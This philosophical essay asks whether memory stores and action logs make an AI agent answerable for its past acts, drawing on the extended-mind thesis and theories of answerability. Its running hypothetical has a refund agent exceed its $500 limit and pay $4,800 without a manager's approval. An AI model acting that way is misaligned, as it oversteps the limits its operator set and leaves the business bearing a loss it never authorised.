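# Whether stored memory and action logs can make an AI agent answerable for what it did

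## How an AI agent keeps a record of its past, and what it is to answer for an act

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as producing text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles its input text, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) equates an agent with the model plus the harness. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and check documents. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and controls its settings and records.

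Agents work in sessions, each of which is one continuous run. When a session ends, the harness discards the text the model was working from, and the next session starts without it unless someone has kept a record and supplies it again. Many agents therefore come with notes, searchable stores or logs of what they did. Philosophers use the example of Otto, an imagined man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook, to consider whether such records could count as the agent's own memory. Another question is whether something that learns of its past only by reading about it can answer for what it did.

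### A refund on Monday, a question on Friday

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can look up orders, open the shop's policy file and send instructions to the payment system. It is instructed to leave refunds above $500 to a manager. On Monday the agent approves a refund of $4,800. The harness logs the payment, and before the session ends the agent writes in its notes that the goods arrived broken and that the customer had been with the shop for years. On Friday the manager notices the loss. She opens a fresh session of the same agent, gives it the log and the notes, and asks why it approved the refund.

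The agent will almost certainly produce a fluent reply. It may cite the broken goods, admit that it went over the limit and propose to refer such cases to her in future. It is harder to settle whether this reply counts as answering for the act. On Friday the agent has the same model, tools and instructions as on Monday, but its only access to Monday's session is the text she has just given it. She could have given that text to a new clerk, or to a rival company's model, and received a plausible explanation from either.

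### Why a language model carries nothing over

A language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The harness sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model computes a reply. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. The computation does not change the weights, and no other variable in the model keeps a history. A follow-up question therefore needs a new prompt, p′, that contains whatever matters from the first exchange. Chatbots paste the earlier conversation into each new prompt, so a series of separate computations feels to users like one continuous conversation.

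So continuity within a session has to be engineered, while the reset between sessions happens by default. During Monday's session, the harness keeps adding to the prompt: the customer's message, the policy file, the order record and the text the model has produced so far. All of this is in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. Friday's session opens a new window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a new session as beginning with "partial amnesia". The amnesia is only partial because the weights still supply everything the model learned in training, including how refunds generally work.

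Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues point out in their survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) that resetting an agent between sessions lets a designer judge safety one session at a time, because nothing from last month can interfere if the prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its tool calls. Once an agent keeps records, an old note can influence a new action, so that argument no longer holds.

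Developers could instead train the model on each day's events, which would change its weights. Van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications. Ding and colleagues found no system of this kind that could trace a piece of behaviour to the update that produced it and then reverse that update, so the manager could not find Monday's refund in the weights.

### What each kind of record holds

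By Friday, traces of the refund could in principle sit in several places, and they differ in content and in authorship.

| | What it holds | Who writes it | What it offers on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge and skills | The developer, through training | Nothing about this refund |
| Context window | The text the model is working from now | The harness, the user and the model | Nothing, until someone puts it there |
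| Retrieval memory | Notes, past cases and facts, in a store outside the model | Often the agent; sometimes people or other agents | The line about broken goods |
| Action log | Tool calls and their results | The harness | A payment call for $4,800 and its confirmation |
| Self-report | The agent's own account, in words, of what it did or why | The agent | The reply it composes for the manager |

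The action log is valuable as evidence because it does not depend on the agent's choice of what to keep. But it records the act without the reason. The manager can see from the log that the agent opened the policy file before it paid, and she may infer that the limit was in the context window at the time. She cannot tell from the log how much the limit affected the decision, if at all. The line in the notes does give a reason, but the agent wrote that line, so it is also a self-report, made on Monday and saved by the harness.

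In working systems the two kinds of material often mix. The records of past runs that Zhou and colleagues describe contain decision points, tool calls, failures and outcomes, but also the agent's reflections on them. A reader then needs to know each record's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, from what source, and how it has changed since. Ding and colleagues find that the typical agent log stores only the text, without its provenance. The context window adds to the problem because text in it has no source label unless someone adds one. On Friday the model receives both the payment system's confirmation and the agent's own excuse as plain text.

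### How a past act gets back into view

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual mechanism in detail. While the agent works, the model can ask to create or change a file in a memory directory, and the operator's application carries out the request. Anthropic's system automatically adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to check the directory before doing anything else, to record its progress and thoughts, and to assume that an interruption may wipe its context at any moment. Developers can also restrict the notes to a particular topic. Much of what the agent can learn in Friday's session about its earlier work depends on what it wrote down at the time. If it wrote nothing on Monday about the $500 limit, a search of its notes won't show why it exceeded the limit.

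The record must also survive, in files that the operator stores on a disk, in a database or elsewhere. Anthropic advises operators to limit the size of these files and delete those that haven't been read for a long time. The model can also request deletions and replacements. Some systems store a passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. Passages on similar subjects have similar embeddings, so software can find them without matching the exact words.

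When a later session begins, the agent has to find the right item. In the guide's example, a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The model lists the memory directory, which contains a file of service guidelines and a file of refund policies. It opens the guidelines, choosing them from little more than the file names, and then asks the user for details of the ticket. Systems that use embeddings choose by closeness of meaning instead. Either method can fail to find the right item. Zhou and colleagues observe that the system then behaves as though it had never remembered the item, so the manager could not tell from the agent's reply alone whether it had failed to find a note or had never written one.

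The last step is insertion, in which the application returns the contents of the file and the harness places them in the context window. Only then can they affect what the model produces. Even then the effect is uncertain, since Ding and colleagues cite findings that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long context. The model's only access to Monday's events is through whatever stored text the software has moved into its prompt.

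Research has concentrated on the parts of this process that make agents useful. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations they address. Retrieval came up in 269 and writing in 200. Auditing, which means reconstructing the records that justified a given action, came up in 88, and only 27 offered any form of rollback, the reversal of decisions that a bad record caused. The sample doesn't cover the whole field, but most of the search rounds looked for work on auditing, deletion and rollback, so the shortage is probably real. Answering the manager's "why" requires an audit in this sense, and the audit is possible only if the system saved links between records and actions at the time. Without those links, she can inspect what the agent's notes contain now, but not which of them the agent relied on when it paid.

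### Three set-ups

An operator can arrange an agent's record in three main ways. With a loaded log, the harness puts the full record into every session, so Friday's session opens with Monday's refund already in the context window. With searchable memory, the agent looks up past events when it chooses. With an audit log, only the operator can read the record, so an agent that has to explain Monday's refund has no record of it to consult. When the manager in the example hands the agent the log, she turns an audit log into a loaded one for the length of that conversation.

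Searchable memory is the most common basis for agents in 2026. Zhou and colleagues judge that a short working context plus an external store underlies most practical memory systems in commercial assistants and coding agents. They associate loading the whole history with early systems. This approach is easy to build and inspect, and it can work well for short tasks, but the record soon outgrows the context window. In the standard design, computation also grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the log roughly quadruples the work.

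Partial loading, however, is routine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the coding agent Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context window, then loads the user's written instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes. The notes hold preferences, corrections and lessons, not a log of acts. Both the instructions and the notes are loaded as context, not as enforced rules, so a developer who wants to make an action impossible has to block it in the surrounding software. The shop's $500 refund limit must have been text for the model to read, because a limit inside the payment system would have stopped the call.

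Audit logs tend to accompany searchable memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes the memory of agents that Anthropic hosts for other companies as a set of files that the agent can read and write. Developers also get a log of every change, which shows the agent and session that each memory came from. They can restore an earlier version, redact content from the history, and let several agents share one store. Netflix and Rakuten are among the companies that use this memory system. A developer can therefore know more about where a memory came from than the agent that reads it.

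### Causing, attribution, answering and accountability

"Responsible for the refund" can mean several things. The agent caused the loss if it was part of the chain of events that moved the money, as the payment server also was. The refund is attributable to the agent only if approving it counts as the agent's own doing. If a fault in the payment system had turned an approval of $48 into $4,800, the agent would have helped to cause the loss without approving that sum. An agent is answerable for an act if it is open to the demand to give and defend its reasons, and accountable if it is open to blame, sanction or the demand for redress. Different parties can be answerable and accountable for the same act. When a child breaks a window, for example, the neighbour may ask the child why and send the parents the bill.

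Writers on agent engineering often use "accountable" more loosely. Ding and colleagues include it in their definition of an always-on agent, whose behaviour depends on what it has stored from earlier sessions. Such an agent must keep an identity across restarts, so that it "can be held accountable for what it did before". It must also maintain lasting records of its own and use them in later action. Where those records have consequences, Ding and colleagues also require "temporal accountability", which means that the system should track what information it had at each point and its grounds for acting, and that there should be a way to find and repair corrupt records. This is a sound standard for logging, but a shop could fully meet it without anyone blaming the agent or asking it anything. A stored reason is also not yet an answer, because somebody still has to defend it or give it up when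 the manager objects.

The clause about identity also assumes a good deal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, asks whether an agent remains the same one when its memory moves to a new substrate, and which of two copies is the original. Foster says that accountability depends on such questions, but classes them as long-term problems that are not yet understood well enough to tackle directly. They could still arise in the shop, since the manager could open twenty sessions on Friday, give each the same log and notes, and put her question to all of them.

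The more generous of two possible conclusions is that the right records make the agent answerable. With the log and its notes in view, the agent is in roughly the position of a person who has forgotten a decision but has a diary, and the manager is right to ask it about Monday's refund. The other conclusion is that records only help the operator to answer. In that case, the agent on Friday is a quick and articulate reader of a file, and its reply is one more piece of evidence about Monday. The shop must give the reasons, because it gave a language model access to its payments with only a line of text as a limit. The choice between these conclusions affects what the manager should do if the agent's explanation is a bad one. If the agent is answerable, she can press it to defend the decision or take it back. Otherwise, she should check the explanation against the log and then review her own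 settings.

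## Otto's notebook and the case for counting an agent's records as its memory

A well-known argument supports the more generous conclusion that an agent with the right records resembles a forgetful person with a diary. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued that some of people's beliefs can exist outside their heads, for example in a notebook. If that is true of people, an agent's notes might be its memory in the same sense, and the agent the manager questions on Friday might remember Monday.

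### Inga, Otto and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, where players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. From such cases, Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process would count as cognitive when done in the head, it also counts as cognitive when done outside it. This is now known as the parity principle.

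Their main example applies this to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. She believed this even before she recalled it. Philosophers call that a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent one, which a person is thinking about at the moment. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto also had the belief before he looked, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. Together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains where he goes. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but walks to 51st Street because he once wrote down the wrong address.

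Behind this lies functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of its role in guiding thought and action, whatever it is made of. The view does not turn every handy document into part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case, often called the trust-and-glue conditions:

- **Constancy.** The notebook is always there, and Otto rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it.
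- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds without checking it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier point, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people may pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. The other conditions can be met to different degrees. Inga's friend Lucy retrieves her memories slowly, but she still believes what they contain as long as she can reach them. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening his Filofax less clearly believes its contents, and a book that Otto consulted only once would hardly count.

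At the end of the paper, Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from the mind to the self. In their view, Otto is best seen as a system made up of an organism and its external resources. They argue that anyone who denies this would have to shrink the self to whatever is passing through consciousness. They also suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

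### The argument for agents

Gertler's *The Narrow Mind* sets out the Otto argument in numbered steps in order to attack it. A version for agents might run as follows.

1. An agent's records of its past acts guide its later reasoning and action as standing beliefs guide a person's.
2. Whatever plays the role of a standing belief for a subject is one of that subject's standing beliefs, wherever it sits.
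3. The agent is a subject that can have beliefs.
4. So the agent's records of its past acts are its standing beliefs about what it did.
5. To have standing beliefs of this kind about one's past acts is to remember them.
6. So an agent with such records remembers its past acts.

Step 2 applies the parity principle to belief. Step 3 has to be stated for agents because, while nobody doubts that Otto has a mind with or without his notebook, people dispute whether a language model has beliefs at all. The parity principle can at most extend a mind that already exists, so improving a model's stored records will not settle that separate dispute.

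Step 1 depends on how the operator has arranged the records.

| Condition | Loaded log | Searchable memory | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constancy | Met: the record is in every session | The store is always there, but the agent may not consult it | Not met |
| Easy access | Mostly met, though models can overlook items in a long text | Met when the search finds the right item | Not met |
| Automatic endorsement | Likely, but nothing guarantees it | Likely, but nothing guarantees it | Not met: the agent never sees the record |
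| Past endorsement | Not met: the harness wrote the log | Arguably met for notes that the agent wrote itself | Not met |

The loaded log best meets the conditions that Clark and Chalmers care about most, but it is the least like a closed notebook in a pocket. The model processes the log throughout the session, as if Otto always had the page open in front of him, so its contents are more like occurrent beliefs than standing ones. Searchable memory is closer to Otto's arrangement, and its notes may even meet the condition of past endorsement, if an earlier session of the agent counts as the same agent and writing a note counts as accepting it.

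An audit log does not count as the agent's memory, though it may well be part of the operator's. In the refund example, the manager hands the agent such a log on Friday, and the agent reads it once. The agent is like someone consulting a library book, so even on Clark and Chalmers's view it did not believe what the log contains before reading it. The line about broken goods in the agent's own notes is a better candidate for its memory.

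Searchable memory also revives the objection that Otto believes beforehand only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street only when he looks. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the "Otto 2-step" and replies that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. He argues that Otto uses the notebook just as unthinkingly, so the extra step adds nothing to the explanation. Many agents, however, do take an extra step, because the model has to request a file before it can read it, and an explanation that left out the request would be incomplete. An engineer could remove this difference by having the harness fetch the relevant records automatically, which would make the agent more like Inga.

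### How fast, and how often, an agent must consult its records

In *Memory in the Loop* (July 2026), Khan and Lipizzi try to make the conditions precise enough to measure. They interpret constancy and easy access as a limit on delay. They argue that a store can count as part of an agent's working memory if consulting it takes little time compared with one step of the model's reasoning, which lasts about a second. A store inside the agent's own process returns a result in about 100 microseconds, while a typical cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times as long.

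They express the limit as a formula for how many lookups an agent can afford per reasoning step:

f = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c)

Here β is the share of total time that memory may take up, r is the duration of a reasoning step, and c is the time one lookup takes, including turning the query into an embedding. With β at 10 per cent and r at one second, the fast store with a local embedding model allows about 953 lookups per step. A cloud store with a networked embedding model allows 0.36, so the agent cannot check its memory even once per step.

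Khan and Lipizzi tested whether delay in looking up records changes what agents do. They gave two small GPT-5 models a stream of 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. Each model could see only the last four exchanges and had to decide whether to investigate each alert or skip it as a duplicate. Before an investigation went ahead, ordinary code called the guard checked a store of past investigations and blocked repeats. Each turn contained six alerts, and the guard had 100 milliseconds per turn for its lookups. Once the time ran out, the remaining investigations went ahead unchecked. The store gave the same correct answers in every condition, and only the delay varied.

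| Added delay per lookup | Redundant investigations, out of 12 possible |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

The figures are averages over five sets of alerts for each model, and the gap between the fastest and slowest stores is statistically significant (p = 0.0079). But at 110 milliseconds no lookup fits within the allowance, so that row describes an agent with no guard. The models caught about five of the twelve duplicates on their own. Khan and Lipizzi also tried loading the store's contents into the prompt once at the start of each turn. The models then made only 0.4 to 0.6 redundant investigations, which on this task was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the fastest store. Khan develops the fast store used in the tests.

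Another experiment shows that speed is not enough. A user planning a trip mentioned five requirements early on and asked the agent to list them later, after those messages had dropped out of its view. Without memory tools, four GPT-5 models recalled none of the five, even when told that earlier messages would disappear. They recalled all five when instructed to restate every requirement in each reply, which kept the list in view. When they instead had tools for saving and recalling information, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. The agents saved up to 17 items, many of them the same requirement in different words, but read from the store only once per run. That read returned at most eight items, so duplicates crowded out other saved requirements. When Khan and Lipizzi added a check that silently blocked duplicate entries, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

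Khan and Lipizzi concede that this store does not qualify as extended working memory, and they attribute the failure to a lack of automatic endorsement. Their results suggest that the store instead failed on constancy, because the agent didn't consult it often enough. In every run, the agent's final list contained exactly the requirements that the read had returned, so it accepted whatever it found. The agent's instructions partly explain why it consulted the store so rarely, since they told it to use the recall tool when the user asked for earlier information and gave no other occasion for using it.

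The speed limit matters less in the refund case, because remembering on Friday what happened on Monday is a job for long-term memory. Khan and Lipizzi class Otto's notebook as long-term memory because finding a page takes seconds, which is too slow for working memory by their formula. A database that takes a tenth of a second would be fast enough, as Lucy's slow recall is for her, but the agent still needs a reason to open the right file.

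A further condition comes from *The Library Theorem* (Mainen 2026), which is mainly about how much an agent must read to find something. Mainen proves that the number of pages read grows in proportion to the size of an unindexed store, but only with the logarithm of the size of an indexed one. In tests on random strings with GPT-4o-mini, an agent with an index needed a median of one page however large the store, against 21 pages without an index when there were 500 items. When Mainen scrambled the index, accuracy at 500 items fell from 94 to 58 per cent, which is good evidence that the agent had been following the index and, like Twin Otto, went wrong because its record was faulty.

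The agent did much worse when the store held encyclopedia entries on topics familiar from its training. With a two-level index, accuracy dropped from 90 per cent at 100 entries to 27 per cent at 200. In most trials with 200 entries, the agent never opened a page of data and instead produced plausible answers from its training until it reached its text limit. Mainen concludes that an external store extends cognition only if the agent consults it and treats it as authoritative. That condition is sound, but familiar content cannot fully explain the failure, because the same model answered every question about 200 entries correctly with a simpler, one-level index. Mainen reports results for the newer GPT-5.4 only on random strings, where it made no mistakes.

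A model learns in training why shops approve refunds, so on Friday it could give the manager a reasonable explanation without opening its notes. She can check whether it opened them, because the log records each request for a file.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

Adams and Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind, argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Clark and Chalmers show only that Otto's notebook is closely connected to his thinking, not that it is part of his thinking. They call the inference from one to the other the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their paper opens with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, the nerves that run to a muscle are closely connected to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. On this view, being easily reached and trusted cannot make a file part of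 an agent's mind.

Adams and Aizawa propose that a process must involve non-derived content to be cognitive. Thoughts, they hold, have such content because their meaning doesn't depend on people agreeing on it, as the meaning of ink on a page does. Clark replies that neither a neuron nor a notebook is a thinker by itself, and that what counts is the part each plays in the whole system. He imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them back later. We would surely call this memory, although the words have their meaning by convention. At most, he says, stored words must be linked to states that have meaning of their own.

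This reply works well for Otto, because his brain supplies those states. For an agent, it leads back to step 3. The log and the notes are text, which gets its meaning from convention, and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has meaning in its own right. A critic could accept everything Clark says about Otto and still deny that the agent has a mind that its notes could be part of.

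Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence, however, is now out of date. They argued that brains process information in a distinctive way, and pointed out that the brain could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions while personal computers, phones and DVD players could not. Computers can now do both. This does not refute their requirement of non-derived content, but it makes the requirement harder to defend by listing what machines cannot do. Khan and Lipizzi do not try to refute the objection. They say that their claim holds only for readers who already accept functionalism, and that their measurements are valid either way.

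Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, take a more deflationary view of agents' memory. They argue that people should stop treating language-model agents as normal agents, because the underlying model keeps no state from one call to the next, varies its output at random and reacts strongly to small changes in wording. External memory does not solve these problems, they argue, because "Memory is just another form of context". It only gives the model more text, which the model may contradict.

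The description is accurate, but it does not refute the parity argument, because Otto's notebook is also just visual input to his brain. The argument depends on whether the record reliably guides what the agent does next, which can be tested. In Khan and Lipizzi's trip-planning runs, the record did so every time the agent read it, but Mainen's encyclopedia trials show that an agent may not read it at all. Neither task is much like explaining a disputed decision, where the model has more room to drift from the record. Perrier and Bennett have a stronger case when they say that memory stores blur the boundaries between agents. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in their stores, and an operator can swap one store for another in the middle of a job.

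### Extended minds without extended selves

If Clark and Chalmers are right about the self as well as the mind, the case for holding the agent answerable is much stronger. The model retains nothing from Monday, but the stored records persist. If those records are part of the agent, the system that approved the refund on Monday and the system that answers on Friday share more than a model that thousands of other customers also use.

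Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook and his ordinary standing beliefs are on a par, but concludes that neither belongs to the self, which includes only occurrent states. She points out that the notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him an occurrent belief when he reads it. If Twin Otto misread his own handwriting as "53rd Street", he would walk there whatever the page said. She also imagines Elsa, whose beliefs a demon controls. The demon is always present, Elsa cannot help accepting what it supplies, and she once agreed to let it take over, so the arrangement meets all four conditions. Yet when Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the demon is exactly the sort of thing she means. An AI agent is in a similar position, because other parties can put text into its prompt and it will often act on that text without question.

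Clark and Chalmers object that such a self would lack continuity over time. Gertler replies that a person's passing thoughts belong together because one organism produces them, just as cars from one factory form a group even though the factory is not itself a car. This reply fits agents poorly. The nearest thing to a factory is the model, which also produces the output of every other agent built on it, including agents run by rival shops. On Gertler's view, then, the agent on Friday would be no more closely tied to Monday's refund than those other agents are.

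Her most awkward example for defenders of the extended mind is a shared notebook. Otto's twin Ingo also has Alzheimer's, and the two write in one book and trust each other's entries completely. Each would then have the other's beliefs, and neither would have special access to his own. Clark replies that if scientists found a way to let one person look into another's memories, the memories would still belong to the second person, and that exclusive access is just how human memory happens to work.

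This seems right for a museum's address, since two people can share that belief without harm, but an entry that begins with "I" is different. Anthropic already lets several hosted agents share one store. If twenty agents read the line "I approved the refund because the goods arrived broken" and each automatically endorses it, all twenty will believe they approved the refund, and nineteen will be wrong. Anthropic's change log can show a developer which session wrote the line, but the agents would also need that information to tell whose action they were reading about.

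Harris (2019), in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*, takes a middle position, accepting that minds extend but denying that selves do. On this account, Otto and his notebook form a larger system, Otto+, which believes the museum is on 53rd Street before anyone opens the notebook. This avoids some implausible conclusions about people. A man who always carries a phone book does not believe thousands of phone numbers, although the system of man and book might. A student who copies the textbook onto cards and cheats with them does not thereby know chemistry. Harris adds that a ship's navigation team can work out the ship's position without any one sailor expanding to include the whole team. And if the notebook were part of Otto, he would no longer have a memory problem, but in fact he still has one and uses the notebook to cope with it. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, examines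 several accounts of what makes someone the same person over time and argues that none of them yields an extended self.

Some of this carries over badly to software. Otto was a complete person before he bought a notebook, so he can easily be contrasted with Otto+, but an agent has no such earlier self. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as the model plus the harness, and it would be natural enough to include the store as well. This makes the extended reading easier to accept for agents than for people. But if the store helps to make the agent what it is, the agent's identity depends on how someone else manages its storage, which is not usually true of a person. An operator who swaps the store may have swapped the agent, and one who deletes Monday's notes on Thursday may have left no agent on Friday that can answer for Monday's actions.

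### A fact about a museum and a deed

At least one paper uses the extended mind to argue that an AI could be morally responsible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that artificial agents can be sources of moral good and evil but cannot be morally responsible because they have no minds. In *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, Pellegrino and Garasic (2020) reply that he rules out responsibility too soon. They argue that if human knowledge often arises from a system of brains, tools and surroundings, then knowledge might also arise from a system with no biological parts. They call this the "Extended parity thesis". An AI of this kind could have knowledge and therefore a mind, which would, at least at first sight, qualify it for moral responsibility.

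Pellegrino and Garasic present this as a conditional argument. It assumes that the extended mind thesis is defensible, along with certain claims about collective persons and their intentions, and it aims to show only that responsible AI is conceivable. But it moves too quickly at two points. First, Clark and Chalmers added a notebook to a person who already had a mind, whereas the extended parity thesis does not require a person. Second, Pellegrino and Garasic take for granted that responsibility requires mental powers. That is a reason to deny that things without mental powers are responsible, but it does not show that anything with knowledge is responsible. A small child knows many things without being responsible for what they do.

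The Otto example cannot close this gap, because his notebook stores a fact about a museum. Suppose it also contains the line "Lent Peter $4,800 because his roof fell in," and Otto has no other memory of the loan. Peter turns out to be a swindler, and Otto's daughter asks him why he made it. Otto can read out the entry, and if Clark and Chalmers are right, he believed what it says before he opened the book. But his daughter can read the entry herself. She wants him to say whether a fallen roof was a good enough reason, and perhaps to admit that he should have gone to look at it. She asks him because he lent the money, which is true whether or not he wrote it down.

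Parity, then, gives an agent at most a belief about the past. It does not even guarantee a true one, since Twin Otto's belief about 51st Street is false and counts as a belief all the same. A belief that the refund went through because the goods were broken may likewise be wrong about the reason. And the manager, who has read the same notes, can hold the same belief without having approved anything. This is why step 5 of the argument is less innocent than it looks: remembering an act as one's own involves more than believing that it took place. To get from there to answerability, the argument needs something like a seventh step:

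7. If a subject has a standing belief that it performed an act for a certain reason, it is open to the demand to defend that reason.

As it stands, this is false, because a subject can believe such a thing about an act it never performed, as the nineteen agents with the shared store do. Requiring that the subject really performed the act would rule out these cases, but whether Friday's agent did so is the point in dispute. The notebook argument can't settle it, because it relies on Otto being the same man throughout. John Locke's proposal that memory itself makes someone the same person over time would fill this gap, if reading about an act can count as remembering it.

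Another way to close the gap would be to make responsibility a condition of having an extended mind. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams of the pencil example) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy. But they add that cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the whole system takes responsibility for its meaningful activity. An agent that met this requirement would already be doing more than reading files. But someone would have to show that the agent takes responsibility for what is in its notes before counting them as part of its mind, and could not appeal to Otto's notebook to show this.

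## What answering requires: giving one's own reasons

Otto's daughter wants her father to defend or give up his reason for the loan. Some philosophers hold that being open to this kind of demand makes a person morally responsible, and they have worked out in some detail when the demand makes sense.

### Asking for a justification

The usual starting point is T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Angela Smith has built on it to develop what she calls the rational relations view, which holds that people are responsible for whatever reflects their evaluative judgments, meaning their sense of what counts as a reason for what. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, says that people are open, in principle, to demands to justify such things. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can only want an explanation, because nobody's height depends on their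 judgment. Choices do depend on judgment, as do most beliefs and emotions and many careless omissions. Scanlon has since moved away from this position, and Smith notes that his *Moral Dimensions* (2008) no longer ties moral appraisal to even an implicit demand for justification.

The judgments need not be conscious. Smith has described them as "tendencies to regard certain things as having evaluative significance" (quoted in Ramsoomair 2021, *Answering for the past*). Ramsoomair suggests checking for them by asking whether the behaviour would have continued if the person had evaluated the matter differently. A payment inflated by a fault in the payment system fails this check, because it would have gone out however the agent had judged the customer's complaint. If the agent chose to pay $4,800, it might not have done so had it weighed the complaint against the limit differently. Put this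 way, the condition sounds like one a language model could meet, though Smith wrote it for people and assumes that they have judgments.

### Three kinds of responsibility, or one

David Shoemaker thinks this account leaves too much out. His *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) treats the three as separate kinds of responsibility, so someone may be responsible in one way and not in another. In his sense, an act is attributable to a person if it expresses who they are. People are accountable if others may sanction them, even if only by showing resentment, for flouting the demands of a relationship. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgment and accountability their regard for others.

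Shoemaker gives the example of a mother who still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she thinks him worthless. He argues that her care reflects who she is, even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith doubts that she has no reasons. A woman who gave the boy up at birth would probably not feel the same way, which suggests that the mother cares because of their shared history, and she could give that history as a reason.

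Shoemaker distinguishes answerability from accountability using two versions of a marriage. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, missing her hints that she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his affairs and swings a golf club at him. Smith replies that George is answerable in both, and that only the seriousness of his failure differs. If Martha lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed. Smith concludes that accountability is simply answerability where someone has broken a specific obligation.

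This disagreement affects how much anyone concedes by calling an AI agent answerable. If Shoemaker is right, the manager could demand the agent's reasons for the refund and still consistently hold that it makes no sense to blame the agent. On Smith's view, an agent answerable for the refund is also open to moral criticism if the refund broke a moral norm, though how severe the criticism should be is a separate question. People who want to say that agents must explain themselves but can never be at fault therefore need Shoemaker's distinction, or one like it.

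### A forgotten birthday and a forgotten reason

Smith uses her best-known example, a forgotten birthday, to argue that people can be responsible for more than what they choose. In Ramsoomair's retelling, someone forgets their partner's birthday and protests that they did not choose to forget. This doesn't answer the partner, who wants to know why the birthday mattered so little, since somebody who cared enough would probably have remembered. The question makes sense even though there may be a good excuse. Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, observes that people commonly blame one another for such lapses, as if they could have done otherwise, but also describes the opposing hypothesis that remembering and forgetting are beyond our control. Smith's argument can survive that hypothesis, because it depends on what the lapse reflects, not on whether anyone could have prevented it.

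In this example the forgetting is itself the offence. Someone who does something and later forgets why is in a different situation. Smith says in a footnote that such a person need not remember the reasons she took to justify her act. It is enough that she had such reasons and that it is reasonable to expect her to defend them.

Unlike forgetting a birthday, an AI agent's loss of memory between sessions reflects no judgment of the agent's, because the harness discards Monday's context whatever the agent treats as important. The agent's choice of what to write down is more like forgetting a birthday. It left out the $500 limit, and the manager could reasonably ask why. Smith's footnote applies to the refund itself. If the agent had reasons on Monday, losing them does not end the question. But it is reasonable to expect Friday's agent to defend those reasons only if they were its own.

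### Being open to the question and being able to reply

Shoemaker would disagree with that footnote. He argues that a demand for justification is a form of communication, and that it is pointless to address one to someone who cannot reply. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, responds that people ask "why?" for at least two purposes. They may want a report of the other person's reasons, or they may want that person to defend or disavow the act. Hubbs borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A petty thief, asked why he stole something, says "I don't know" or "I just felt like it." He has no justification to report. Yet he accepts the question, which he would reject if he had taken the thing believing it was his. He can also disavow the theft, though since it is already done, he can only do so by admitting that he had no business taking the thing. Hubbs concludes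 that the thief is answerable even though he has no answer.

Someone with amnesia can be in a similar position. Suppose a human clerk approved the $4,800 refund on Monday, then lost all memory of the week in a cycling accident on Wednesday. On Friday she cannot report her reasons. The manager can still ask her why she approved it, because she made the decision and probably still has the trait that may have led to it, a readiness to bend a rule for a pleasant customer. Once she has read the file, she can say that broken goods did not justify going over the limit and that she should have called someone.

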